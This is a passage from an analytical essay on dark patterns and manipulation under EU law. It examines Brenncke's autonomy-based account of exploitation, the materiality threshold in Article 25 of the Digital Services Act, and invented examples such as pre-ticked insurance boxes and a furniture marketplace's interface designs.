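Parmer also doubts that Gibert can find a suitable right for every wrongful case. In one example, Molly and Sue both like Tom, who is not tall. Molly tells him, truthfully, that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will conclude that Sue is not interested. Gibert explains the wrong by saying that Tom has a right not to be misled. Parmer considers this ad hoc, because Gibert has no general theory of which rights against interference people have. Gibert would also have to explain why people so often complain of manipulation if manipulation as such is never the problem.

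The saleswoman's method resembles drip pricing, since both use a first price to influence how people judge a later one. But the customer can read the tie's full price on its label, while the hotel guest misjudges a total that the law entitles her to know. This explanation of the difference appeals to a right to information, as Gibert would expect, so Brenncke's first category fits Gibert's view rather well.

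The fifth category fits Gibert's view badly. It is hard to name an independent right that a grey "Reject" button infringes, and inventing a right to equally bright buttons would be ad hoc in the way Parmer criticises. A legislature can create such a right, so Gibert's view does not undermine statutes that list particular practices. It would be less helpful to a court considering a design that no statute lists. Under the autonomy standard, the court would at least know to ask whether the design impairs users' ability to make an informed decision and act on it.

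### Open and unintended violations

None of the first five categories requires an intention. Their tests concern what a design does to people's decisions, and the DSA describes dark patterns as practices that impair choice "either on purpose or in effect". The categories also don't require the influence to be hidden. Negative friction is usually visible, and Brenncke allows that a non-neutral presentation can violate a consumer's autonomy even when they reflect on it, provided it deters them from choosing one of the options.

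The categories therefore cover designs that a definition of manipulation as hidden and intended influence would leave out:

| Design | Does it violate autonomy? | Is it manipulation, if manipulation must be hidden and intended? |
|---|---|---|
| The recipe app's payment page in its first week | Yes, because buyers misread the price | No, because nobody intended it |
| A four-screen cancellation page, copied to meet a deadline | Yes, if it deters people from leaving | No, because the designer had no such aim |
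| A consent pop-up that returns until the user agrees | Yes, if it wears users down | No, if users can tell why it returns |
| An insurance box, pre-ticked to raise sales | Yes, for buyers who agree without reflecting | Yes, for buyers who overlook it |
| A decline button that insults the user | Only if it deters people from declining | No, because users can see what it is doing |

A regulator can thus object to the first three designs without calling them manipulation, provided their effects are serious enough. But it must decide whose decisions to examine. Helberger, Sax and colleagues (2022) explain in *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy* that EU law on unfair commercial practices normally considers an average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. Groups that are vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity receive stricter protection. Helberger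 and colleagues argue that most, if not all, consumers are potentially vulnerable online, because firms can discover each person's weaknesses and adapt to them.

Brenncke maintains that Article 25 also protects consumers with biases, so a firm cannot defend itself by arguing that a perfectly careful user would have found the "reject" option. But a personalised interface might mislead only the few people whose habits it exploits and have almost no effect on the average user. To detect this, a regulator would need the firm's results for each group that saw a different version.

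## Exploitation and the exploiter's gain

A regulator can use the same test results to find out whom a design misled and what the firm earned from it. A recital of the DSA mentions "exploitative design choices" that steer users towards actions which benefit the platform but may not be in the users' interest, so the platform's benefit is part of the complaint. Brenncke observes that legal scholars often accuse firms of exploiting consumers' biases but rarely define exploitation, and builds a definition from the work of the philosophers Joel Feinberg and Alan Wertheimer.

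### Four elements

To exploit people is to take unfair advantage of them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001). The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry adds that the word seems to have acquired this sense only in the 19th century. Brenncke divides the idea into four elements:

1. The exploited person has some characteristic, or is in some circumstance, that another party can use. Feinberg thought that almost any trait would do. For interfaces, it is a bias, such as the tendency to stay with a default.
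2. The exploiter takes advantage of it. A firm does this by designing a page that triggers or worsens the bias and so steers consumers towards a particular choice.
3. The exploiter gains, and would not have gained in this way without the bias and the design.
4. Taking advantage in this way breaches a normative standard, such as fairness or respect for autonomy.

Brenncke also requires harm, but measures it against the standard in the fourth element, so breaching that standard is itself a harm. A deal can therefore harm someone even if it leaves them better off. In an example from the philosopher Mayer, a sweatshop worker is better off than she would be unemployed but earns less than a fair employer would pay her.

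The fourth element separates exploiting biased consumers from merely dealing with them. Nearly everyone has biases, so if selling to a biased person were exploitation, most daily purchases would be exploitative. A consumer's bias also doesn't establish how the firm behaved. Even taking advantage of someone's situation is not always wrong, and Wertheimer distinguishes it from taking *unfair* advantage. A locksmith who charges the usual rate to a man locked out at midnight profits from the man's bad luck without exploiting him.

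Some philosophers add that the exploited person must be vulnerable. In *Exploitation*, Vrousalis (2017) counts vulnerability accounts among the main types of exploitation theory. Brenncke leaves vulnerability out because neither a narrow nor a wide sense of the word works well in EU consumer law. Ruth Sample uses it narrowly, mainly for people whose basic needs are unmet. But the EU rule on pre-ticked boxes protects every consumer who faces one, including the rich and healthy. In the wide sense, everybody is vulnerable because anybody might come to harm. Requiring vulnerability in this sense excludes no one and adds nothing, because exploitation already involves actual harm.

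This argument shows only that vulnerability is not a separate requirement. Vulnerability may still make exploitation worse. Suppose one airline pre-ticks the insurance box for every passenger, and another does so only for passengers travelling to a funeral. Both may meet all four elements, but most people would think the second airline's conduct more serious.

### Unfair outcomes and unfair methods

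Philosophers disagree about which standard exploitation breaches. Outcome theories locate the wrong in how the parties divide the benefits of a deal, for example when an employer keeps far too much of what a worker produces. Process theories locate it in how the exploiter brought the deal about, such as by pressure or concealment. Inclusive theories require both an unfair division and a fault in the process that explains it. The theories give different verdicts on three ways of selling travel insurance:

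| Sale | Outcome theory | Process theory | Inclusive theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through a pre-ticked box that the buyer overlooks, at a fair price | Not exploitation | Exploitation | Not exploitation |
| By an open offer, at three times a fair price | Exploitation | Not exploitation | Not exploitation |
| Through a pre-ticked box that the buyer overlooks, at three times a fair price | Exploitation | Exploitation | Exploitation |

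Most philosophical accounts are outcome theories, but ordinary opinion may be closer to an inclusive theory. Ferguson's *The Left and Right Share a Moral Theory of Exploitation* reports a study in which people across the political spectrum understood exploitation as the unjust use of power to secure unequal outcomes.

Outcome theories face what philosophers call the nonworseness problem. Suppose a factory owner is morally free not to open a factory in a poor town. If the owner opens one and pays badly, the workers agree to the terms and are better off than they would be without the factory. It is hard to explain how the owner can wrong them by making them better off than the owner was obliged to.

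Ferguson (2025), in *Exploitation’s grounding problem*, argues that exploitation is wrong primarily because the consent is invalid, and that an unfair division does not explain the wrong. On this view, many standard examples of exploitation may not be wrong, because the people in them validly consent.

That result is surprising for sweatshops, but it does not weaken the complaint about pre-ticked boxes. A passenger who overlooks the box has not agreed to buy insurance in any ordinary sense. The nonworseness problem does not help the airline either, because if she did not want the insurance, she would have been better off had the airline never offered it.

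### Why Brenncke chooses an autonomy theory

Brenncke chooses between the theories by asking which fits existing EU law. The main evidence is Article 22 of the Consumer Rights Directive, which entitles consumers to a refund for extras sold through pre-ticked boxes. This right does not depend on the price, so a passenger can reclaim the cost of insurance even if it was good value. The rule must therefore be aimed at the method of sale, which rules out both outcome theories and inclusive ones.

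An economic theory fits no better. On the version Brenncke considers, a practice is exploitative if it reduces total welfare, the combined benefit to firms and consumers. But total welfare stays the same when money only moves from passengers to an airline. It falls only if someone wastes resources, for instance when firms spend heavily to compete for inattentive customers. Brenncke concludes that under this theory the firm would be exploiting the market and not its customers. An economist might accept that, since waste is a good reason to regulate whoever the victim is, but the theory would not explain what the passenger has to complain about.

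Dignity theories are closer to the passenger's complaint. In one version, an exploiter disrespectfully uses another person as an instrument for their own ends. Brenncke has two main objections to using such a theory in EU law. First, most commentators treat the right to dignity in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights as absolute, which would leave no room to weigh it against a firm's interests, and courts would probably apply such a strict right only in extreme cases. Second, Article 22 permits the extra charge if the consumer expressly consents, but a trader can violate people's dignity even with their express consent.

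Brenncke therefore adopts an autonomy theory, under which taking advantage of a bias is wrong when it violates the consumer's ability to make a reflective decision. This fits the directive's requirement of express consent, the disclosure rules, and the DSA's recital, which mentions autonomy. It also explains why a consumer can have a complaint without losing money.

This argument is about how to read the law, so someone could accept all of it and still think EU law should be changed to protect consumers from unfair prices as well.

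### A pre-ticked insurance box

An invented example illustrates the third element, the gain. Suppose an airline sells travel insurance for €20 and keeps €8 of it as commission, with no costs of its own. It tests two versions of its booking page, each on 10,000 passengers who buy a ticket. 1,200 passengers (12%) buy insurance when the insurance box is unticked, and 3,400 (34%) do when it is pre-ticked.

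The airline's gain from ticking the box is the difference in uptake times the margin:

(3,400 − 1,200) × €8 = 2,200 × €8 = €17,600

The airline earns €27,200 in commission from the pre-ticked page, but it would have earned €9,600 of that anyway. Only the remaining €17,600 counts as the exploiter's gain, because the bias and the design must cause that gain.

Even €17,600 may overstate what the airline gained by violating anyone's autonomy. Some of the extra buyers may have noticed the box, thought about it, and been glad of the reminder. If a survey found this was true of 700 of the 2,200, the airline would have gained €12,000 from the other 1,500.

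The calculation also leaves out some passengers who overlooked the pre-ticked box but would have bought insurance from either page. They may have a complaint, because they paid for insurance without deciding to, just like the 1,500. But the airline earned nothing extra from them, so if the gain has to come from the person exploited, the airline did not exploit them.

Now suppose a second airline uses an identical page, copied from a template, and has identical results, except that it passes the whole €20 to an insurer that only breaks even. The gain is 2,200 × €0 = €0. Its passengers are as unaware as the first airline's and lose as much money. But if exploitation requires a gain, only the first airline exploits anyone.

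Brenncke could reply that the second airline does gain, since he treats the consumer's additional payment as the trader's gain when he discusses Article 22. That payment is the right amount to refund, because the passenger lost it, but it is a poor measure of the airline's gain from the design. An airline that has to hand over the full €20 is no better off for having collected it.

Profit can be a misleading sign of exploitation too. If all airlines pre-ticked the box and competition forced them to spend the proceeds on lower fares, the first airline's €17,600 would take €1.76 off each of its 10,000 tickets. The airline would keep none of the money, and attentive passengers would fly more cheaply at the expense of inattentive ones. It would be odd to say that the exploitation had stopped because the airline had given the money away, especially to other customers.

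### Moral weight and moral force

Wertheimer distinguishes the moral weight of exploitation, which is how wrong it is, from its moral force, which concerns what society or the state should do about it. The two can differ widely because a ban has effects of its own.

Badly paid factory work may be a serious wrong, but closing the factory could leave the workers with nothing. The pre-ticked box is a much smaller wrong, at €20 a passenger, yet the case for banning it is strong because anyone who wants insurance can still tick the box. A few passengers who would have wanted the insurance will forget to buy it, but the airline can prevent this by making everyone answer yes or no, with neither selected in advance.

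Brenncke uses the distinction to explain why meeting all four elements does not settle whether the law should step in. A legislator should also consider any other harm to consumers, the firm's freedom to trade and to express itself, and whether the consumer benefits from a deal that would not otherwise take place. These considerations may justify allowing the practice, but it is still wrong. Similarly, a government can allow the factory to stay open and consistently say that its owner treats the workers badly.

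The exploiter's gain could belong on either side of the distinction. Brenncke assigns it to moral weight, holding that the extents of the harm and the gain together determine how intense the wrong is. The gain therefore also affects whether a design crosses the DSA's threshold for prohibition.

### Does a larger gain make the injury worse?

If the first airline's commission fell from €8 to €2, its gain would fall from €17,600 to €4,400, but the passengers would still see the same page, overlook the same box and pay the same €20. On an autonomy theory, the injury is the interference with their ability to decide, which the airline's contract with its insurer does not affect.

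This is a problem for Brenncke, who also says that all the theories he compares judge exploitation by its effect on the exploited person. He quotes Wertheimer's remark that exploitation is not a "free floating evil". If so, a larger gain should make exploitation worse only when it makes things worse for the victim.

Some of the theories that Brenncke rejects would explain why the exploiter's gain matters. On an outcome theory, the deal is unfair because the exploiter takes an excessive share, so a larger share makes it more unfair. On a dignity theory, the exploiter uses the victim for the exploiter's own ends, so the gain is at least part of what makes the exploitation wrong. An autonomy theory gives no obvious reason for the gain to matter.

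Seeking a gain seems to make the exploiter's conduct worse, even if it doesn't make the injury worse. Whether the exploiter actually gains makes no difference to the conduct. Someone who reads a friend's diary to sell it to a newspaper seems to behave worse than someone who reads it out of curiosity, but the difference lies in the motive, which is the same whether or not the sale goes through. If the insurer went bankrupt before paying any commission, the first airline would have gained nothing, but it would have behaved no better.

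The hypothetical recipe app shows the converse. Its misleading payment page brought in an extra €48,000 a month before anyone at the firm knew why. The staff would have been just as careless if it had brought in €480 a month.

The size of the gain therefore seems to measure neither the injury nor the blame, and matters more for deciding what to do. A firm that earns €17,600 a month from a design has a strong incentive to keep it, and its competitors have a reason to copy it. If the firm expects to pay less than that in fines and refunds, it may sensibly carry on. It would be clearer to count the gain under moral force, where these considerations belong.

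### Renzo on serving another person's ends

Massimo Renzo's account might still connect the manipulator's benefit to the injury. He holds that manipulators wrong people by using, for their own ends, those people's ability to choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Renzo argued in 2025 that this is a special way of treating a person as a mere means, which Kant thought wrong.

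The airline does need its passengers to keep making decisions. A passenger compares flights, picks one, types in her card number and presses "Pay", all for her own reasons, and she buys the insurance along with the flight. If the airline planned this, she can complain both that it misled her and that it used her own decision-making for its gain.

Under Renzo's argument, she has this complaint whether the commission is €8 or €2. She would have it even if the insurer went bankrupt and the airline received nothing, because the airline would still have used her. So the argument supports a condition about the manipulator's aim, but gives no reason to think that a larger gain is worse. It doesn't cover the second airline if that airline copied the page without any thought of selling more insurance. Because it relies on the idea of using someone as a means, it is closer to the dignity theory that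 Brenncke rejects for EU law than to the autonomy theory he adopts.

### Designs meant to benefit the user

Paternalistic designs are the hardest test of the gain condition, because the designer wants nothing for itself. Suppose a charity runs a booking site and pre-ticks travel insurance, which it sells at cost, because its founders have seen uninsured travellers ruined by hospital bills. Many travellers overlook the box, and it sells insurance as effectively as the airline's does.

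Whether the charity gains depends on what counts as a benefit. Feinberg and Wertheimer count the fulfilment of a person's purposes, goals or values as a benefit. Brenncke uses this wide sense to interpret the EU's rule against "undue influence", in which a trader exploits a position of power to put pressure on a consumer. On this reading, the trader benefits just by being able to apply the pressure. The charity also gains in this sense, because it wants travellers to be insured and they are.

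Renzo reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He argues that someone who manipulates a target for the target's own good adopts the target's happiness as an end, but does not treat the target as free to decide whether and how to pursue it, and so is "still imposing" an end. This seems right about the charity, since many of its travellers never decided they wanted insurance.

Renzo's account is less convincing when the target has already chosen the goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into keeping to her decision. Renzo would say that Irving's end is for Tonya to achieve her goal, and he imposes this end on her. But it is a stretch to say that he uses her when the only plan he serves is hers. Renzo's account does explain why it would have been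 better for Irving to help her honestly. Tonya's complaint may just be much weaker than the travellers'.

Other objections to the charity's box do not depend on any gain. Sunstein applies both the Kantian and the welfarist arguments against manipulation to paternalistic coercion as well. The welfarist argument is that outsiders who make people's choices for them are likely to lack critical information. The charity, for example, cannot tell which travellers already have insurance through a credit card or an employer, and those travellers pay €20 for cover they already have.

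Counting fulfilled purposes as gain makes the condition very easy to meet, because anyone who deliberately influences a choice and succeeds has achieved a purpose. It also makes exploitation depend on intent, although Brenncke holds that exploitation in EU consumer law need not be intentional. To know whether the charity gained, a regulator would have to find out what its founders wanted. Financial gain does not depend on intent in this way, since a firm can earn money from a page that nobody meant to be misleading.

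A gain condition independent of intent would therefore have to be limited to benefits that a regulator can measure without asking about motives. Money would qualify, as would personal data collected through cookie banners and time spent on social media. This narrower condition would exclude the charity, even though its box would still violate the autonomy of travellers who overlooked it. Those travellers would have the same reason as the airline's passengers to want their €20 back.

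## When an autonomy violation is material enough to prohibit

A ban stops a platform from using a design on anyone, including people who don't mind it, so it needs a stronger justification than a €20 refund that undoes one sale. Most minor interferences with autonomy, such as a confusingly worded menu, do not justify a ban. An interference is material when it is serious enough for a law to prohibit it. Article 25 of the DSA contains the word "materially" but does not define it. Brenncke argues that intent, hiddenness and the exploiter's gain help explain when an interference with autonomy is material.

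### The three limbs of Article 25

In the text the Council of the European Union published, Article 25 bans interfaces that deceive users, manipulate them, or "otherwise" materially distort or impair their decisions. It is unclear whether the materiality threshold applies to all three, and much depends on the word "otherwise". Suppose a library forbids readers to burn a book "or otherwise seriously damage it". This implies that burning a book seriously damages it, so a librarian who sees a reader burning one does not also have to prove serious damage. Read the same way, Article 25 treats deceiving or manipulating users as ways of materially distorting or impairing their decisions.

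*The Legal Uncertainty of the Regulatory Regime Governing Online Choice Architecture* (Jakubek, 2026) reports that legal scholars disagree about how the materiality threshold applies. Some apply it to every limb of the prohibition, some presume that deception and manipulation meet it, and some apply it only to the third limb. The last two readings give the same results unless a platform can rebut the presumption.

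Trivial cases are awkward for both of those readings. If a social network says that a group has 5,000 members when it has 4,980, it causes a false belief that matters to almost nobody. A court that does not want to prohibit this must either apply the threshold to deception or define "deceives" narrowly enough to exclude it. If it does the latter, it is still deciding what is material, but as part of defining deception.

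The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) against the social network X restates a preliminary finding that X's "verified" badges deceive users about which accounts X has vetted, "thereby materially distorting or impairing" their ability to judge those accounts. The decision does not settle whether deception is always material or whether a regulator has to establish materiality as well as deception, because "thereby" fits either view.

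The third limb contains a smaller ambiguity, because "materially" might modify only "distorts". Even a slight impairment would then be enough. But almost anything that distorts people's ability to decide also impairs it, so the materiality threshold would hardly ever matter. That is a good reason to apply "materially" to both verbs.

### On purpose or in effect

The recitals that introduce an EU law explain it and guide its interpretation, but do not impose duties. Recital 67 of the DSA describes dark patterns as practices that materially distort or impair users' choices "either on purpose or in effect". Jakubek concludes that the ban does not require intent, which seems right at least for the third limb.

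It is less clear whether the ban covers a practice that is meant to distort choices but has no effect. Suppose a platform tries to make a menu confusing, but every user understands it. Jakubek describes the ban as depending on the intended or the achieved effect, which would cover this failed attempt. The more natural reading is that the ban does not cover it, because a practice that distorts nobody's choices has not purposely distorted them.

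Other parts of the act mention intention. Article 23 requires platforms deciding whether to suspend a user for misuse, such as repeatedly posting illegal content, to consider the user's intention where they can identify it. Recital 81 mentions interfaces that "intentionally or unintentionally exploit the weaknesses and inexperience of minors", so the drafters evidently thought a design could exploit people without anyone intending it. Both passages make it harder to argue that Article 25 implicitly requires intent, though neither settles what "manipulates" means.

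The recital also offers weak evidence on whether manipulation must be hidden. The article uses the phrase "deceives or manipulates", while the recital uses "deceiving or nudging". If the drafters meant the same thing by both, manipulation need not be hidden, because a nudge can be open. But a ban on all nudging would cover a reminder to save one's work, so the drafters probably did not choose the word very carefully.

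Article 25(3) allows the Commission to issue guidelines on how the ban applies to particular practices, and names three:

- giving some choices more prominence when asking users for a decision
- asking users again for a choice they have already made, especially with pop-ups that interfere with their use of the service
- making it harder to end a service than to subscribe to it

None of these descriptions mentions the designer's state of mind, and users can hardly miss the repeated pop-ups. The recital adds examples such as default settings that are very difficult to change. It states that platforms may still offer users new services and that lawful advertising is not in itself a dark pattern. According to Jakubek, the Commission had issued no guidelines by early 2026, and the EU's Court of Justice had not yet ruled on the article.

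### Conduct that other laws cover

Article 25 applies only to online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, and generally exempts small firms. An airline that sells tickets on its own website is probably not an online platform, and neither is a recipe app that only sells subscriptions.

The second paragraph of Article 25 excludes practices covered by the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's main law against unfair treatment of consumers, or by the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs personal data. Lawyers disagree about what "covered" means. If it means "prohibited", Article 25 can forbid a confusing page that the directive allows. In 2025, however, a higher regional court in Bamberg, Germany, read the exclusion as applying to everything businesses do towards consumers, whether or not the directive allows it.

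The court's reading is practical because a platform can tell which law applies without first working out whether its design is unfair. Jakubek rejects it, arguing that the directive covers only unfair practices and not those it permits. The court's reading would also leave consumers little protection under Article 25, which is hard to reconcile with a recital about cancelling subscriptions and abandoning purchases.

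Even on the gap-filling reading, the gap left for Article 25 may be shrinking, because the directive may now do more to protect consumers with biases. The directive judges a practice by its effect on an average consumer. Many lawyers took that consumer to be rational, and Brenncke saw a need for Article 25 partly because it also protects users with biases. Jakubek reports that the Court of Justice has since accepted in *Compass Banca* that biases can affect the average consumer too.

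Jakubek takes the GDPR to apply to designs that aim to make users disclose more personal data. The exclusion for data protection therefore probably removes most cookie banners from Article 25, although they are among the most familiar dark patterns. The meaning of "materially" will still matter for other designs, and for financial services sold online, where a later EU rule repeats Article 25's wording without these exclusions.

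### Brenncke's argument from manipulation

Brenncke argues in four steps:

1. According to the wording of Article 25, manipulating users is a material distortion or impairment of their ability to decide.
2. Manipulation violates autonomy because it does one of the things described in his other five categories, such as causing false beliefs or wearing people down.
3. Calling a violation manipulation adds that someone intended it, that it was hidden, and that the exploiter gained from it.
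4. These additions therefore explain why the violation is material and why the law prohibits it.

In a footnote on the practices listed in Article 25(3), Brenncke describes materiality differently, as the result of weighing several factors. He mentions three:

- how far the design harms users' autonomy
- how much the platform gains
- what other harm it does to consumers, such as making them pay for something without realising it

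The platform's gain is the only factor that appears in both accounts. The two accounts are compatible if intent and hiddenness matter for the limb on manipulation and the weighing applies to the third limb. The recital gives some support to the last factor by mentioning decisions with "negative consequences" for users. It gives less support to the platform's gain. Designs that steer users towards actions that benefit the platform are only one example in an expressly non-exhaustive list, so that benefit cannot be a requirement.

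Brenncke does not say how to weigh these factors against each other, so a court would have to decide whether a slight interference that earns a platform millions is more material than a severe one that earns it nothing.

### Does the conclusion follow?

The argument's first step depends on the disputed reading of "otherwise". If the materiality threshold applies separately to every limb, a court can find that a platform manipulated its users but not materially, and the first step fails.

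If Brenncke reads the word correctly, though, his conclusion also applies to deception, which would be material by the article's wording. His definition of deception requires neither intent nor gain, so on this reading a violation can be material without either.

Brenncke could reply that violations are material for different reasons. On this view, a false belief about a price is serious in itself, whereas a brightly coloured button may be objectionable only if someone uses it covertly and for profit. This defence is plausible, but Brenncke would then have to concede that a sufficiently bad effect on users is enough on its own to make a violation material.

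The second step assumes that the other five categories cover every violation. The example of the banking app that offers loans to an upset user casts doubt on this assumption.

Even if the first three steps are true, the fourth does not follow automatically. Armed robbers often plan ahead, for example, but planning is not why the law treats armed robbery as serious. The best argument for Brenncke's inference is that all manipulation is material while some violations in the other five categories are not, so the difference presumably comes from whatever manipulation adds. But legislators may instead have assumed that manipulation usually has a severe effect, just as they assumed that pre-ticked boxes usually bypass reflection.

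### The supposed agreement on intent and hiddenness

The third step relies on Brenncke's statement that scholars commonly recognise intent and hiddenness as necessary elements of manipulation. For this he cites an article by Marcello Ienca on artificial intelligence and manipulation, and a work by Susser and colleagues. A few paragraphs earlier, he cites the same Ienca article when describing "considerable disagreement" about what manipulation requires.

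Many writers include both conditions, so "commonly" is defensible. But there is no general agreement on hiddenness. Klenk, Noggle and Cohen all reject it as a requirement, and nagging is a good counterexample.

Intent has wider support, but mostly in a weak form. Noggle, Baron and Cohen all seem to accept that a manipulator aims to influence someone. That aim cannot explain why manipulation is serious, because nearly every shop and advertiser has it. An intention to exploit a weakness or lead people astray could explain it, but the three writers disagree about whether manipulation requires such an intention.

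Legal definitions of dark patterns do not agree either. King (2025), in *Protecting User Autonomy in the Digital Age*, quotes one by Luguri and Strahilevitz that begins with designers who "knowingly confuse users" or make it difficult for them to express their preferences. A designer can know that a design confuses people without wanting it to, and users are often well aware of a difficulty. King contrasts this definition with two official EU definitions that focus on how a design affects people's decisions.

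Brenncke's best reply is probably that he does not need philosophers to agree if a court is willing to give "manipulates" a technical meaning. Users would lose little protection if the court limited the word to hidden and intended influence, because the third limb would still cover open or unintended designs with a material effect. This leaves open whether hiddenness and intent help a court assess materiality.

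### Blame and damage

In Article 25, "materially" describes how much an interface distorts or impairs users' ability to decide. A platform that builds a page to confuse users deserves more blame than one that copies the same page from a template, but the two pages impair users' decisions equally.

The same is true of the gain, since the airline's passengers made the same decisions whatever commission it earned. On this view, intent helps determine what penalty the platform deserves, and gain helps determine how large a fine is needed to remove the incentive. In its decision on X, the European Commission examines "intent or negligence" in the section on the fine. However, its reasons for finding a breach also include X's awareness of the problem and X's financial incentives, so it does not fully separate blame from damage.

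One reason to consider intent and gain when deciding what is material is that they can be evidence of the effect. A regulator who knows the airline's extra earnings and its commission per policy can work out how many extra policies it sold because of the box. A firm that sets out to confuse people and keeps testing its pages will probably succeed. But if the regulator already has the sales figures and a survey of what buyers understood, intent and gain add little evidence.

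Another defence is that when a regulator bans one way of confusing users, a platform that wants to confuse them will probably look for another. This is a good reason for closer supervision and perhaps a larger fine, but it does not make the original page's effect more serious.

Brenncke could also say that "material" means important enough, all things considered, for the law to act. Lawyers use the word broadly, and his footnote suggests this reading. A court could then count blame directly. But the article's test is whether the interface *materially distorts or impairs* an ability, which is more naturally a question about users than about the provider's conduct.

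### Counting hiddenness twice

Hiddenness seems more relevant to damage than intent does, because people can hardly correct for an influence they do not notice. But most of the five categories already account for this. An overlooked insurance box violates a buyer's autonomy because she agrees to the insurance without thinking about it. If a court treats the violation as more serious because she overlooked the box, it counts the same fact twice.

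Negative friction, such as a long cancellation procedure, is usually visible to users, so hiddenness does not make the violation more serious. Yet such a procedure may stop far more people from doing what they want than a hidden trick does.

The best reply distinguishes hiding what a buyer is agreeing to from hiding that the page is steering her. Only the first is part of the violation. The second can do further damage, because someone who does not realise why she keeps making the same mistake is likely to go on making it. If a visible trick catches her once, and an equally effective hidden one catches her every month for a year, the hidden trick has impaired twelve decisions instead of one.

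This is a good reason to care about hiddenness, but the additional damage consists of the eleven further decisions, so a court that counts all twelve has already included that damage. Hiddenness is then most useful when nobody has measured how often a design misleads the same people, because it suggests that they may be misled often.

### What the effect limb leaves over

The third limb prohibits any violation of autonomy that materially affects users' decisions, regardless of intent, hiddenness or gain. Whether a design is manipulative can therefore matter only if its effect is not material. On Brenncke's account, the limb on manipulation would extend the ban to designs with lesser effects, provided they are intended, hidden and profitable.

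In Farronato and colleagues' experiment with cookie banners, hiding the "reject all" button had a much larger effect than visual changes did. If a platform outside the exclusions used similar designs, hiding the button would probably have a material effect. The visual changes might not, but a regulator could perhaps still prohibit them as manipulation if the platform chose them covertly to make money.

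The size of platforms suggests that a court should consider how many people a design affects, as well as how likely it is to affect each of them. The DSA classifies a platform as very large when it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Steering even 3% of them means steering 1.35 million people, and legislators may reasonably want to stop a firm from doing that on purpose. One might defend this extension on those grounds, but the argument is about effects, which a court could consider under the third limb.

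A better defence is that the limb on manipulation makes some cases easier to prove. Measuring an effect may take months, and the platform may have replaced the page by then. If designers followed an internal memo instructing them to make the refusal option hard to find, a regulator could rely on the memo and the page without running an experiment. So the three factors would still have some use, but as a shortcut for the regulator rather than an explanation of why violations are material.

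### Four designs on one marketplace

An invented marketplace, on which companies sell office furniture, can illustrate how the rules differ. Its users are companies, so the directive on consumers does not apply, and none of the designs involves personal data. (Brenncke developed his categories for consumers, but a busy office manager can overlook a line of text just as easily.) Each figure compares a design with a plainer alternative:

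- The page for buying advertisements highlights the most profitable of three packages in orange, in order to sell more of it. All three prices are equally clear. Out of 1,000 companies, 330 choose the package instead of 300. The marketplace gains €40 from each of the extra 30, or €1,200.
- A pop-up asks companies to let the marketplace share their sales figures with advertisers, and returns at every login if they refuse. Out of 1,000 companies that refused at first, 350 agree within a month, compared with 50 if the marketplace asks only once more. It gains €1 from each of the extra 300, or €300.
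- Subscribing takes one click and cancelling takes two. Out of 1,000 companies that start to cancel, 985 finish, compared with 990 if cancelling takes one click. The marketplace gains €20 from each of the five that stay, or €100.
- Optimising software has selected a payment page on which the yearly charge is off the screen on phones. Out of 1,000 subscribers, 250 think they are paying for a single month, compared with 20 on the old page. The marketplace gains €30 from each of the extra 230, even after refunds, or €6,900. Nobody there has noticed the problem.

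The table compares Brenncke's account with two simpler rules. The first prohibits any violation of autonomy, however small, that is both intended and hidden. The second prohibits any violation with a large enough effect, regardless of intent.

| Design | Intent and hiddenness required | Effect-based rule | Brenncke's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted profitable package | Prohibited, if the colour steers companies without their realising it | Probably allowed, because the effect is small and the prices are clear | Prohibited as manipulation, if 30 in 1,000 is enough to count as steering |
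| Repeated consent pop-up | Allowed, because companies can see what it is for | Prohibited, because it wears many of them down | Probably prohibited under the third limb, because the harm is extensive |
| Cancellation one click longer | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, because it deters hardly anyone |
| Optimiser-selected page | Allowed until the marketplace discovers the problem and keeps the page | Prohibited | Prohibited as deception |

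The first two rules give the same result only for the cancellation procedure. The rule that requires intent and hiddenness prohibits a coloured box around a clearly priced package but allows two designs that affect hundreds of companies in every thousand. Brenncke's account avoids allowing those two designs because it also relies on the other two limbs, but it may still prohibit the coloured box.

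The figures also show that the more harmful design can bring the smaller gain. The pop-up gets ten times as many companies to change their decision as the highlighted package does, but earns the marketplace only a quarter as much. A court that gave much weight to the gain could therefore treat the highlighted package as the more serious violation.

### Choosing between the two rules

A rule that requires intent and hiddenness punishes only firms that deserve it, and it leaves designers free to experiment without worrying that a harmless-looking change will turn out to be illegal. But it rewards a firm for not finding out what its software has produced. Firms can also avoid the rule easily, because an influence is no longer hidden once they disclose it. The marketplace could add a line explaining that it highlights its most profitable package to sell more of it. If disclosed nudges work about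 as well as covert ones, as Bruns and colleagues' results suggest for defaults, the line might satisfy the law without much affecting sales.

The main difficulty with an effect-based rule is specifying which effects count. A clear explanation of what the profitable package includes might raise its sales by more than the orange box does, and nobody would want to prohibit the explanation. The rule therefore has to count only the decisions that a design impairs, rather than all the decisions it changes. For the payment page, this means asking subscribers what they thought they were buying. For the pop-up, it means finding out whether companies changed their minds or just wanted it to stop. Even the figure of 300 may be too high, because it may include companies that did change their minds.

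An effect-based rule also needs a threshold, and no single percentage would suit every decision. Misleading 5% of users about a yearly contract may be worse than misleading 20% about the colour of their profile page. The third factor in Brenncke's footnote, other harm to consumers, helps because it lets a court consider how serious a mistake is for users. This leaves much to the court's judgment, but so does a rule that requires the court to decide what a firm intended and what its users could have noticed.

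The most serious objection is that the rule applies to firms that did nothing wrong. The marketplace may have tested its payment page carefully and still missed the problem on one model of phone. Fining it heavily for that would be unfair, but ordering it to change the page would be fair, since its subscribers are paying for a year they did not mean to buy. A law can prohibit designs based on their effect on users, and fine firms based on their intention, knowledge or carelessness.

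## How laws and enforcement treat intent and hiddenness

Several laws already separate the ban from the penalty in roughly this way. None of the rules compared below requires the firm to have gained anything. Only the EU's AI Act contains something like a general intent condition, in the word "purposefully".

| Rule | Intent | Hiddenness | Firm's gain | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Not needed to stop a practice | Not needed, though hiding important information can be a breach | Not needed, but can raise the fine | Likely to make an average consumer take a decision they would not otherwise have taken |
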